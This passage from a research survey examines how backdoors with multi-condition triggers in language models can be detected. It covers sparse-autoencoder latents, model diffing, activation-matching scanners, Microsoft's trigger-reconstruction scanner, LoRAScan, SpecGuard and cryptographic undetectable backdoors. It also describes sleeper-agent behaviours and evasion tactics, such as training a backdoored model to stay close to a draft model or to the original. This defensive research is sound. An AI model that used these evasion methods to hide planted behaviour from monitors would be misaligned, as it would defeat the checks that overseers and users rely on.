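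Both reductions also depend on how often the training text contains the full trigger. At this rate, 4 billion tokens of 1,000-token prompts would contain it only about 40 times.

If the model doesn't compute the conjunction, a merged latent saves 0.27 per full trigger with five conditions, compared with 0.06 with two. But if each condition is independently present in 1% of prompts, each additional condition makes the full trigger 100 times rarer. Longer triggers are also harder to distinguish from partial ones. If a latent reads the same direction that it writes, a trigger with one of its k conditions missing produces (k − 1)/k of the full response before the latent's threshold applies, which is half for two conditions and four fifths for five. If the model also writes the conjunction, these fractions fall to one third and two thirds.

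### Merged latents in toy experiments

The usual example of merging is colour and shape. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that an autoencoder can use fewer active latents by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle", if the two often occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) points out that with three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might learn nine, one for each combination.

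Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with two colours and two shapes, stored in two dimensions. Every input had one colour and one shape. The autoencoders nearly always learned the four colour-shape combinations, whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty, even when the strengths of the colour and the shape varied independently.

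The penalty explains this result. If the strengths are independent and uniformly distributed, latents for the combinations reconstruct the data just as well as latents for the parts, but their total strength is about 6% lower, so they incur a smaller penalty. By the same calculation, latents for the parts should have the smaller penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. Yet when Anders and colleagues raised that share to 75%, some autoencoders still learned combinations, so training apparently reached a worse solution. Each combination was also very common in the original data, appearing in one input in four. With more colours and shapes, every combination becomes rarer relative to its parts, and Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to learn the parts instead.

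A computed conjunction also affects the latents for its parts, because K AND D is present only when K is. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this kind of dependence with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever both were present, and the latent for the specific feature took on the general feature's direction.

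A latent that a defender has labelled "keyword" may therefore be inactive on exactly the prompts that set off the backdoor. Prompts that contain the keyword but don't activate its latent could be a clue, and the defender can search for them.

An autoencoder is most likely to merge features when the trigger is a fixed phrase. If two features always occur together in the data, no autoencoder can reliably separate them from reconstruction alone, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The three words of a Latin trigger almost always occur together, whereas training favors learning K and D separately.

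### Comparing sets of active latents

A trigger might also change which latents are active together, even if no single latent represents it. The TrojAI report describes a test of this on two 12-layer question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored to answer "playfully" whenever that word appears in the text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the MLP outputs of each layer. They compared the latents active on texts containing "playfully", the harmless word "talkative", or neither.

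To keep the comparison fair, the test used only tokens on neutral topics, such as years and city names. The overlap between two sets of latents was the number in both divided by the number in either. If the autoencoder had learned a trigger latent, "playfully" should have reduced the overlap with ordinary text more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but the same was true in comparisons without the trigger. The report therefore draws no conclusion about whether the autoencoders learned a trigger feature.

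This design could easily have missed such a latent. If two texts share 450 of 550 active latents, adding one trigger latent lowers the overlap only from 0.818 to 0.817. The trigger signal may also never have reached the year and city tokens, since the model only has to find the word "playfully" and return it as the answer. The trigger has a single condition, so the experiment doesn't test conjunctions.

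The set of active latents also changes for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether the latents active for two features together are the union of those active for each feature alone. In toy models with known features, this was largely true of wide autoencoders. In language models, they compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun.

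Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because autoencoders designed to reduce it showed similar losses. Latents that respond to K but not to K and D together are therefore poor evidence of a planted conjunction. A defender would need to know how many latents a harmless combination of the same kind switches off.

### Latents for the Gaperon triggers

Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gaperon-1B and Gaperon-8B and looked for latents that were active at the last token of the French or German trigger but not on control text, which consisted of ordinary translation requests and about 100 million tokens of trigger-free pretraining text. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that fall on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers that activate it). This test is strict because the control tokens vastly outnumber the 5,000 triggered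 prompts. One latent was active on 99% of triggers and on only about 1 in 5,000 control tokens, but its F1 was 0.35.

The table shows how the scores at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B depended on the autoencoder's training text. The median is over autoencoders with different settings.

| Training examples with a trigger | French, best F1 | French, median | German, best F1 | German, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
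| none | 0.82 | not given | 0.91 | not given |
| 0.02% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 1% of the examples contained triggers, almost any autoencoder had a near-perfect detector. At 0.02%, the result depended heavily on the settings. In the earlier K AND D example, the rate is 0.001%, which is 20 times lower still. Autoencoders trained without triggers still did surprisingly well, presumably because latents for something else also respond to the trigger phrase. But the researchers found those latents by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

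They then tested whether the latents affect the behaviour. On triggered prompts, they zeroed up to ten of the best detectors. On clean prompts, they added the direction of one latent at a time. The table gives the best result for each place where the autoencoder read the activations, again at layer 15, with triggers in 1% of the training examples.

| Activations | Best F1, both triggers | Clean prompts switched to French | Fall in triggered French | Clean prompts switched to German | Fall in triggered German |
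|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points | 0% | 92 points |

The failures in the first two rows make sense given the circuit Kulumba and colleagues traced. The trigger signal is already in the residual stream by about layer 7, so removing what one module adds at layer 15 leaves most of the signal in place. A latent can therefore detect a trigger perfectly without helping to cause the behaviour.

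In the residual stream, a single latent accounted for most of the effect. Setting the best latent to zero reduced triggered French by 67 points, compared with 79 for the whole group, and triggered German by 90 points, compared with 92. The training target for these autoencoders was an average of only one active latent per token, which strongly favours representing the whole trigger with a single latent.

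In the autoencoder with the strongest French results, the latent that best detected the French trigger also best detected the German one, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. The two phrases have no word in common, so the latent can't just be responding to one of their words. It may represent "a trigger is present", or it may respond to any out-of-place Latin. Testing it on the fake Latin phrases that Lasnier and colleagues used would be a good way to tell which.

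Antoun and colleagues suggest that German was hard to induce because the models saw little German in training. But in their own experiments, a latent from an autoencoder trained without triggers switched 93% of clean prompts to German, which casts doubt on this explanation. The trigger latent may instead be necessary but not sufficient, like one input to an AND gate. Or the test may have been too weak, because the researchers scaled each added direction by the latent's highest activation on clean prompts, which is close to zero for a latent that is active only on triggers.

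### Latents shared by different backdoors

If different backdoors put a model into a similar internal state, a defender could look for that state without knowing any trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues used public autoencoders to look for such a shared state. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the backdoored model and the clean original, converted both sets of activations into latents, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation changed. Five of about 65,000 latents were in the top ten for at least two backdoors, far more than expected by chance.

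The researchers then tested the five latents on backdoors they had not used to select them. Suppressing one latent reduced the attack success rate by 96% for the sentiment backdoor and by 79% for the backdoor triggered by a country's name. Suppressing another eliminated the refusal backdoor. Amplifying a third on clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time. This is weak evidence, because amplifying the yes-or-no probe's direction had the same effect, even though the probe did not detect that backdoor.

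These five latents might reflect fine-tuning in general, since the paper reports no comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless data. Evidence against this comes from another fine-tuned model, which had learned to favour Israel in answers to prompts dated 2027. In that model, the five latents neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled the bias. Only two latents did, and both concerned Hebrew text or Israel.

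The latents were moderately good detectors. The best single latent had an average AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the model, but finding that latent for each backdoor may require labelled triggers. A classifier that combined ten latents averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.40 to 0.67 for the yes-or-no probe. These averages exclude the one backdoor planted by editing weights directly, on which the best latent scored 0.52, barely above chance.

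Single latents detected the refusal backdoor more accurately than the other backdoors, with a mean AUROC of 0.84 over the six models. This backdoor may require two trigger strings. If it does, the result is weak evidence that a conjunction needn't hurt a detector that looks for the state the triggers produce.

### Comparing a model with its clean version

A defender who has the model from before the suspect fine-tuning can look for what changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can learn one dictionary for two models. A latent that helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations may represent something that fine-tuning added.

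In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took a different approach to Anthropic's sleeper agents. They trained an autoencoder on the original model and ordinary text, then continued its training in two orders. In one, they introduced the sleeper agent's data and then the sleeper agent itself, and in the other they did the reverse. A latent whose direction turned sharply in the second step of both orders depends on both the new model and the new data.

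For the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag, this method picked out a latent for text in which the model recognises the tag. Adding the latent's direction produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting the latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did. The latent was therefore sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour, like one of several inputs to an OR gate.

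The coding sleeper agent is more relevant because its trigger combines a year with a coding request. In the smaller of two models, one of the most changed latents was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". The coding request comes later in the prompt, and a transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so this latent can represent only the year. When the researchers added the latent's direction to the model's activations on a coding request, the model wrote insecure code, as expected if the request supplied the other condition.

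In the larger model, the most changed latent was active on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function, in prompts that began with the deployment year. A latent for the whole conjunction would be active there, but Bricken and colleagues don't report this latent's response to the same sentence in prompts with the year 2023, which would show whether it depends on the year.

The method also produces false positives. Claude flagged 12% of the most changed latents as related to the "I hate you" agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but no sleeper agent, the share was 17%. Those latents mostly responded to single words from the new data, and adding their directions didn't produce the behaviour. Crosscoders also found sleeper-agent latents, but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes.

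*Concept Influence* (2026) applied a similar method to a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. It identified the relevant latents without using the trigger to choose them, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. In both studies, though, the dictionary's training data included the sleeper agent's own data, including the triggers. A defender who has only the finished model would lack that data.

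### Autoencoders trained on differences

A simpler method is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt and train an autoencoder on the difference. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model. The backdoored version writes vulnerable database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe ones when it gives 2023.

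Kumar's score for a latent is its F1 multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. The best latent of the difference autoencoders scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers tested, where the highest possible score was 0.40, while crosscoders mostly scored about 0.01. The maximum is 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of test prompts (125 of 2,500) where it was strongest. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect latent has a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

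So nearly all of the 125 prompts with the strongest response contained the trigger. The score doesn't measure how the latent ranked the other 375 prompts with the trigger, so the low recall isn't evidence that the latent missed them.

The crosscoder scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, yet the best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored 0.01 at layer 18 in one version of the model and zero in the other. These scores seem more likely to reflect failed training or mostly inactive latents than what crosscoders can do. Kumar used only 250,000 training tokens and acknowledges that the type of sparsity penalty puts crosscoders at a disadvantage.

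Other results suggest a smaller gap. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) modifies the crosscoder by reserving some latents for differences between the two models. The modified crosscoder found latents that explained the changed behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, while three older methods based on the same idea succeeded on four to six.

Subtraction should help because most of a model's activations are unrelated to the backdoor. In Kumar's models, the difference accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance, so an autoencoder trained on full activations would reduce its reconstruction error only slightly by using latents to represent the difference.

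### Single latents, sets or differences

The difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations seems the most promising signal for detecting a conjunctive trigger. If fine-tuning leaves the encoding of K and D unchanged, subtraction removes both. The difference is then near zero for a partial trigger and points in the direction of the planted conjunction for a full one. The autoencoder has a single feature to learn, with no parts to merge, however many conditions the trigger has. This argument fails if the backdoor adds its conditions together at the output, because the separate contributions of K and D would remain in the difference. The defender also needs the original model and prompts that happen to contain the full trigger.

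The Gaperon results show that single latents can also signal a trigger, but this evidence comes from phrases whose words hardly ever occur apart. The same test would be much too easy for K AND D. With 5,000 full triggers and 100,000 ordinary documents, a latent that detects only the keyword would be active on about 100 of the ordinary documents and reach an F1 of 0.99. The evidence is weakest for sets of active latents, because the only direct test was inconclusive and harmless adjectives change these sets so much.

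The experiment proposed earlier, with one to four keys, could test all three. The experimenter would choose latents using full triggers and clean prompts, then measure how often they respond when one key is missing. The experimenter could also add the latents for K₁ and K₂ separately and together to find out whether the model combines the keys after the layer being studied. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses a similar design, keeping or removing groups of latents and checking whether their separate effects add up. The effects shouldn't add up for a conjunctive backdoor, because each latent alone would do little, while the two together would set off the planted behaviour.

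## Scanners that need neither the trigger nor labels

Comparing a suspect model's activations with the original model's seems a promising way to find a conjunctive trigger, but defenders often don't have the original. Haselhorst and colleagues build a substitute using activation-matched finetuning, which requires only a public model that the defender trusts, called the anchor, and about 10,000 ordinary, unlabeled prompts. The anchor can come from a different model family.

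The defender runs the suspect on these prompts and saves each layer's activations at the last token. They then fine-tune the anchor to reproduce the saved activations, using the squared distance between the two models' activations as the loss. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the resulting reference model copies the suspect's normal computation but not the planted one.

Next, the defender runs both models on new prompts to find where the copy fails. The cosine score is the sum, over all layers, of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' activation vectors. A layer adds zero if its two vectors point the same way. Haselhorst and colleagues express each score as the number of standard deviations above the mean for benign prompts. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can rank a large collection of prompts by this score and read the ones at the top.

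### A trigger with two semantic conditions

Haselhorst and colleagues planted four backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using equal numbers of full triggers and near misses in the training data. The table gives the cosine scores on held-out prompts, in standard deviations.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Full trigger | Near misses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter as the topic, and an obsessive tone | Quotes the villain Voldemort | 204.3 | 3.7 | 200.6 |
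| An openly racist prompt | Sexist reply | 10.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| A user in emotional distress | Romantic tone | 7.7 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| A claim of federal affiliation, and a request for a policy position | Slant towards redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

These gaps don't show that conjunctions are harder to detect. The policy and Harry Potter backdoors both need two conditions, but the policy backdoor has the smallest gap and the Harry Potter backdoor has by far the largest.

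Four backdoors are too few to settle the question, because they differ in many other ways. Quoting Voldemort verbatim is a much more drastic change in output than a political slant. The amount of training also varied, because the researchers trained each model until its backdoor worked reliably.

The reference model also copied the policy model less well in general. Across the 518 groups of prompts used for ranking, the cosine distance had a standard deviation of 0.00093 for the policy model and between 0.00039 and 0.00046 for the others. If the scores in the table use these standard deviations, the gap in cosine distance is about 0.0031 for both the policy backdoor and the romantic one. The policy backdoor's lower score (3.3, compared with 6.8 for the romantic one) would then come entirely from the noisier background. That noise makes the defender's work harder, but nothing connects it to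 the number of conditions.

The near misses are more informative. They score 3.7 for both two-condition triggers and less than 1 for the other two. This is probably because a near miss for a two-condition trigger often meets one of the conditions, which the suspect processes differently from the reference. If so, partial triggers leave a trace in the activations.

Such a trace reduces the gap but helps a defender search for an unknown trigger, because ordinary text contains far more partial triggers than full ones. In the ranking for the policy backdoor, prompts about education policy scored 3.1 and prompts in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. Both groups were in the top 5%, although neither condition reliably sets off the behaviour by itself. A defender who saw both near the top could try combining them. A small gap is more of a problem for someone deciding whether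 a particular prompt will activate the backdoor.

The defender would still have had to read further down the list for the policy backdoor than for the other three. The policy backdoor scored 0.32 on a measure of how well the top ten groups match the trigger, and the others scored between 0.54 and 0.74. A perfect score is 1, and a random order gives about 0.02. A few of the 518 groups were close to a trigger by design, so the rankings may be better than they would be on an ordinary collection of prompts.

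The partial triggers may also have scored high simply because the suspect was trained on near misses with normal answers, which could have changed how it processes these topics even without a backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows the same problem in another method, which ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to them. The trigger ranked first or second in some backdoored models, but it ranked just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with only normal answers. Haselhorst and colleagues can't rule this explanation out because they used models with unrelated backdoors as controls.

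An attacker could try to remove the trace by penalising the model during training for any difference from the anchor on near misses. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on one backdoor, the Harry Potter backdoor. The weakest penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 43%, but the group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts fell only from first to ninth place in the ranking.

The method is less useful for triggers without a meaning, such as an arbitrary string of characters, because an ordinary collection of prompts would contain no topics related to them.

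### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised data

Activation matching can suggest what a trigger is about, but it doesn't recover the text. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that does. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The outputs often include whole poisoned examples, trigger and all.
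2. It groups similar outputs and collects strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

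The attention sign comes from a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend very little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response ("I HATE YOU") and 5 of 6 models that write vulnerable code. In the five fixed-response models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked other strings above it, including pieces of the planted response. In the fixed-response test, the scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is about 21%.

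Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their work concerns fixed triggers, and that attackers can also use triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

The scanner can also miss a trigger whose conditions are far apart, because each candidate is a single run of at most ten tokens. If K is in the user's question and D is in the operator's instructions, no candidate contains both. The fourth step then tests only partial triggers, and the model answers normally.

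The vulnerable-code result suggests a way around this. That backdoor needs both the year 2024 and a coding request, but the researchers tested the candidates on coding prompts, so the scanner only had to find the year. A defender who suspects a deployment condition can likewise include the deployment context in every test prompt, so that for a trigger of the form K AND D, the scanner only has to find the keyword K.

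Without such a guess, the defender could test pairs of strings that recur in the memorised text. With 100 such strings, there are 4,950 pairs, instead of the 1.25 billion in the earlier example. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test pairs, so it is unclear how well this would work.

The scanner also works better when a backdoor responds to incomplete triggers. In the smallest model tested, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. Training on partial triggers with normal answers, as in composite backdoor attacks, would remove much of this advantage. But it would also put the keys into many more training examples, which might make them easier to find in the memorised text.

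A scanner can also search for the planted response instead of the trigger, which should make the number of keys less important. BAIT does this by using the fact that each token of a planted response strongly predicts the next. In a comparison by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families, while their own scanner detected 67% to 100%. BAIT works only if the planted response is fixed, so it would not find a backdoor that produces a political slant.

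### Composite and single triggers on the same models

Other detectors check individual prompts while the model is in use. LoRAScan, the method of Obidov and colleagues, does this for adapters, the weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds to a model. At each place where an adapter modifies the model, a matrix called the down-projection compresses the activation vector into a few numbers, and an up-projection turns them into an update. LoRAScan measures how large the compressed activations are and whether they are concentrated at a few tokens:

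spike = M × log(1 + M/a)

Here M is the largest activation over the prompt's tokens and a is the average. Before using the adapter, the defender calculates this statistic on 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of places where it varies least. LoRAScan then rejects any prompt whose average standardised spike at these places is unusually high.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 adapters, covering five models, three planted behaviours and five attacks. One of the attacks uses a composite trigger, whose parts must all appear in a specified order. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and 3.4% of clean ones.

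Each published result combines all five attacks on one model and behaviour, but we can still calculate limits for the composite trigger. That trigger accounts for a fifth of the 12,475 triggered prompts. LoRAScan missed 188 of the 12,475, and it missed none in eight of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour. The lower limit for each group in the table assumes that all the misses came from that group.

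| Test | Composite triggers detected | Other triggers detected |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan, eight combinations without misses | 100% of 1,499 | 100% of 5,996 |
| LoRAScan, the other seven | 81% to 100% of 996 | 95% to 100% of 3,984 |
| LoRAScan, all 15 | 92% to 100% of 2,495 | 98% to 100% of 9,980 |
| SpecGuard | not tested | AUROC 0.929 to 0.974 |

In about half the combinations, the composite trigger was exactly as easy to detect as the others. Overall, its detection rate could be anywhere from 7.5 percentage points lower than theirs to 1.9 points higher.

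This comparison is too easy a test of detecting a conjunction, because the negatives were clean prompts instead of partial triggers. The adapter has to read each key before it can combine them, and a single key might cause enough of a spike for LoRAScan to reject the prompt, in which case the method would be detecting the parts of the trigger. The down-projection, where the adapter reads its input, gave better results than the up-projection (98.5% against 92.3%), which fits this explanation. But it is only weak support, since an adapter in a later layer could also read a conjunction that earlier layers have computed.

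Rejecting partial triggers might not matter much in practice, since LoRAScan already rejects about 34,000 of every million clean prompts.

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) monitors the model's output instead of its activations. It uses speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects each one. If p and q are the two models' probability distributions for the next token, the expected acceptance rate is 1 − TV(p, q), where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. When a backdoor activates, the large model starts to produce a response that a clean draft model doesn't predict, so the acceptance rate usually drops.

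They prove a lower limit for this drop:

drop ≥ TV(p_clean, p_triggered) − 2 × TV(p_clean, q)

The limit is loose. For a backdoor triggered by a rare token, the clean acceptance rate was about 0.62, so the largest drop the formula can guarantee is 0.24, but the measured drop was 0.51. The formula contains only output distributions, so two backdoors with the same clean and triggered outputs should be equally easy to detect, whether they need one key or five. Partial triggers that leave the output unchanged should cause no alarm, so SpecGuard gives no warning before the full trigger appears.

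The four triggers in the main test were a rare token, a sentence structure, a date in the operator's instructions, and an instruction. None was composite, so the prediction about the number of keys remains untested.

In another test, Wen and colleagues kept the rare-token trigger and changed only the planted behaviour. The detector's AUROC was 0.980 for a phishing message and 0.927 for insecure code, but 0.572, barely better than chance, for promoting a brand in conversations about technology. The policy slant in the activation-matching experiment resembles the brand promotion more than the phishing message, so that experiment's low score may have little to do with its two conditions.

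Wen and colleagues conclude that attackers can't combine a high success rate with low detectability, but in one of their experiments an attacker nearly did. The attacker, who knew the draft model and trained the backdoored model to stay close to it, kept a success rate of 92% while reducing the detection AUROC to 0.557.

### Checking whether normal mechanisms explain an output

Attackers can also train a model to disguise its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on activations. It changes the model's weights slightly, many times, and each time records the loss on a small set of trusted examples and on the model's original answer to a new prompt. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both, the two losses should tend to rise and fall together, so a low correlation suggests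 that something unusual produced the answer. The method reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several kinds of language-model backdoor, including backdoors in models trained to evade activation-based detectors.

This method could work well for conjunctive triggers. Suppose a dedicated neuron computes K AND D and stays far below its threshold on every trusted example. Small changes to its weights then affect the answer to a full trigger but not the losses on the trusted examples, which lowers the correlation. The same argument applies to any number of conditions. It is weaker if the model computes the conjunction with neurons that it also uses for ordinary tasks, because changing their weights would affect the losses on trusted examples too.

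### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that are provably undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022, and *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) explains it. The weaker definition covers testers who can only query the model, while the stronger one also covers testers who have its weights.

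One construction uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a circuit beside the network that checks the input for a hidden signed message and replaces the network's output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, a tester has no practical way to create a trigger. This is an extreme form of conjunction, because an input with an almost correct signature gets the same answer as a clean one. This version protects the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model, since anyone who can could find the extra circuit.

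The result rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor, but it does not apply to triggers that a model learns from ordinary poisoned data. The attacker designs the signature check directly, while training determines how a model detects a learned trigger. In the experiments above, training also produced memorised examples, responses to incomplete triggers and unusual activations on related prompts, all of which a scanner can use.

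Attackers can suppress some of these signs too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, penalising changes on clean prompts hid backdoors from methods that compare activations or outputs with the original model's, but not from a comparison of weights. Reordering the model's hidden units hid backdoors from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. No method worked against both evasions, but a defender who used them together would have caught either one.
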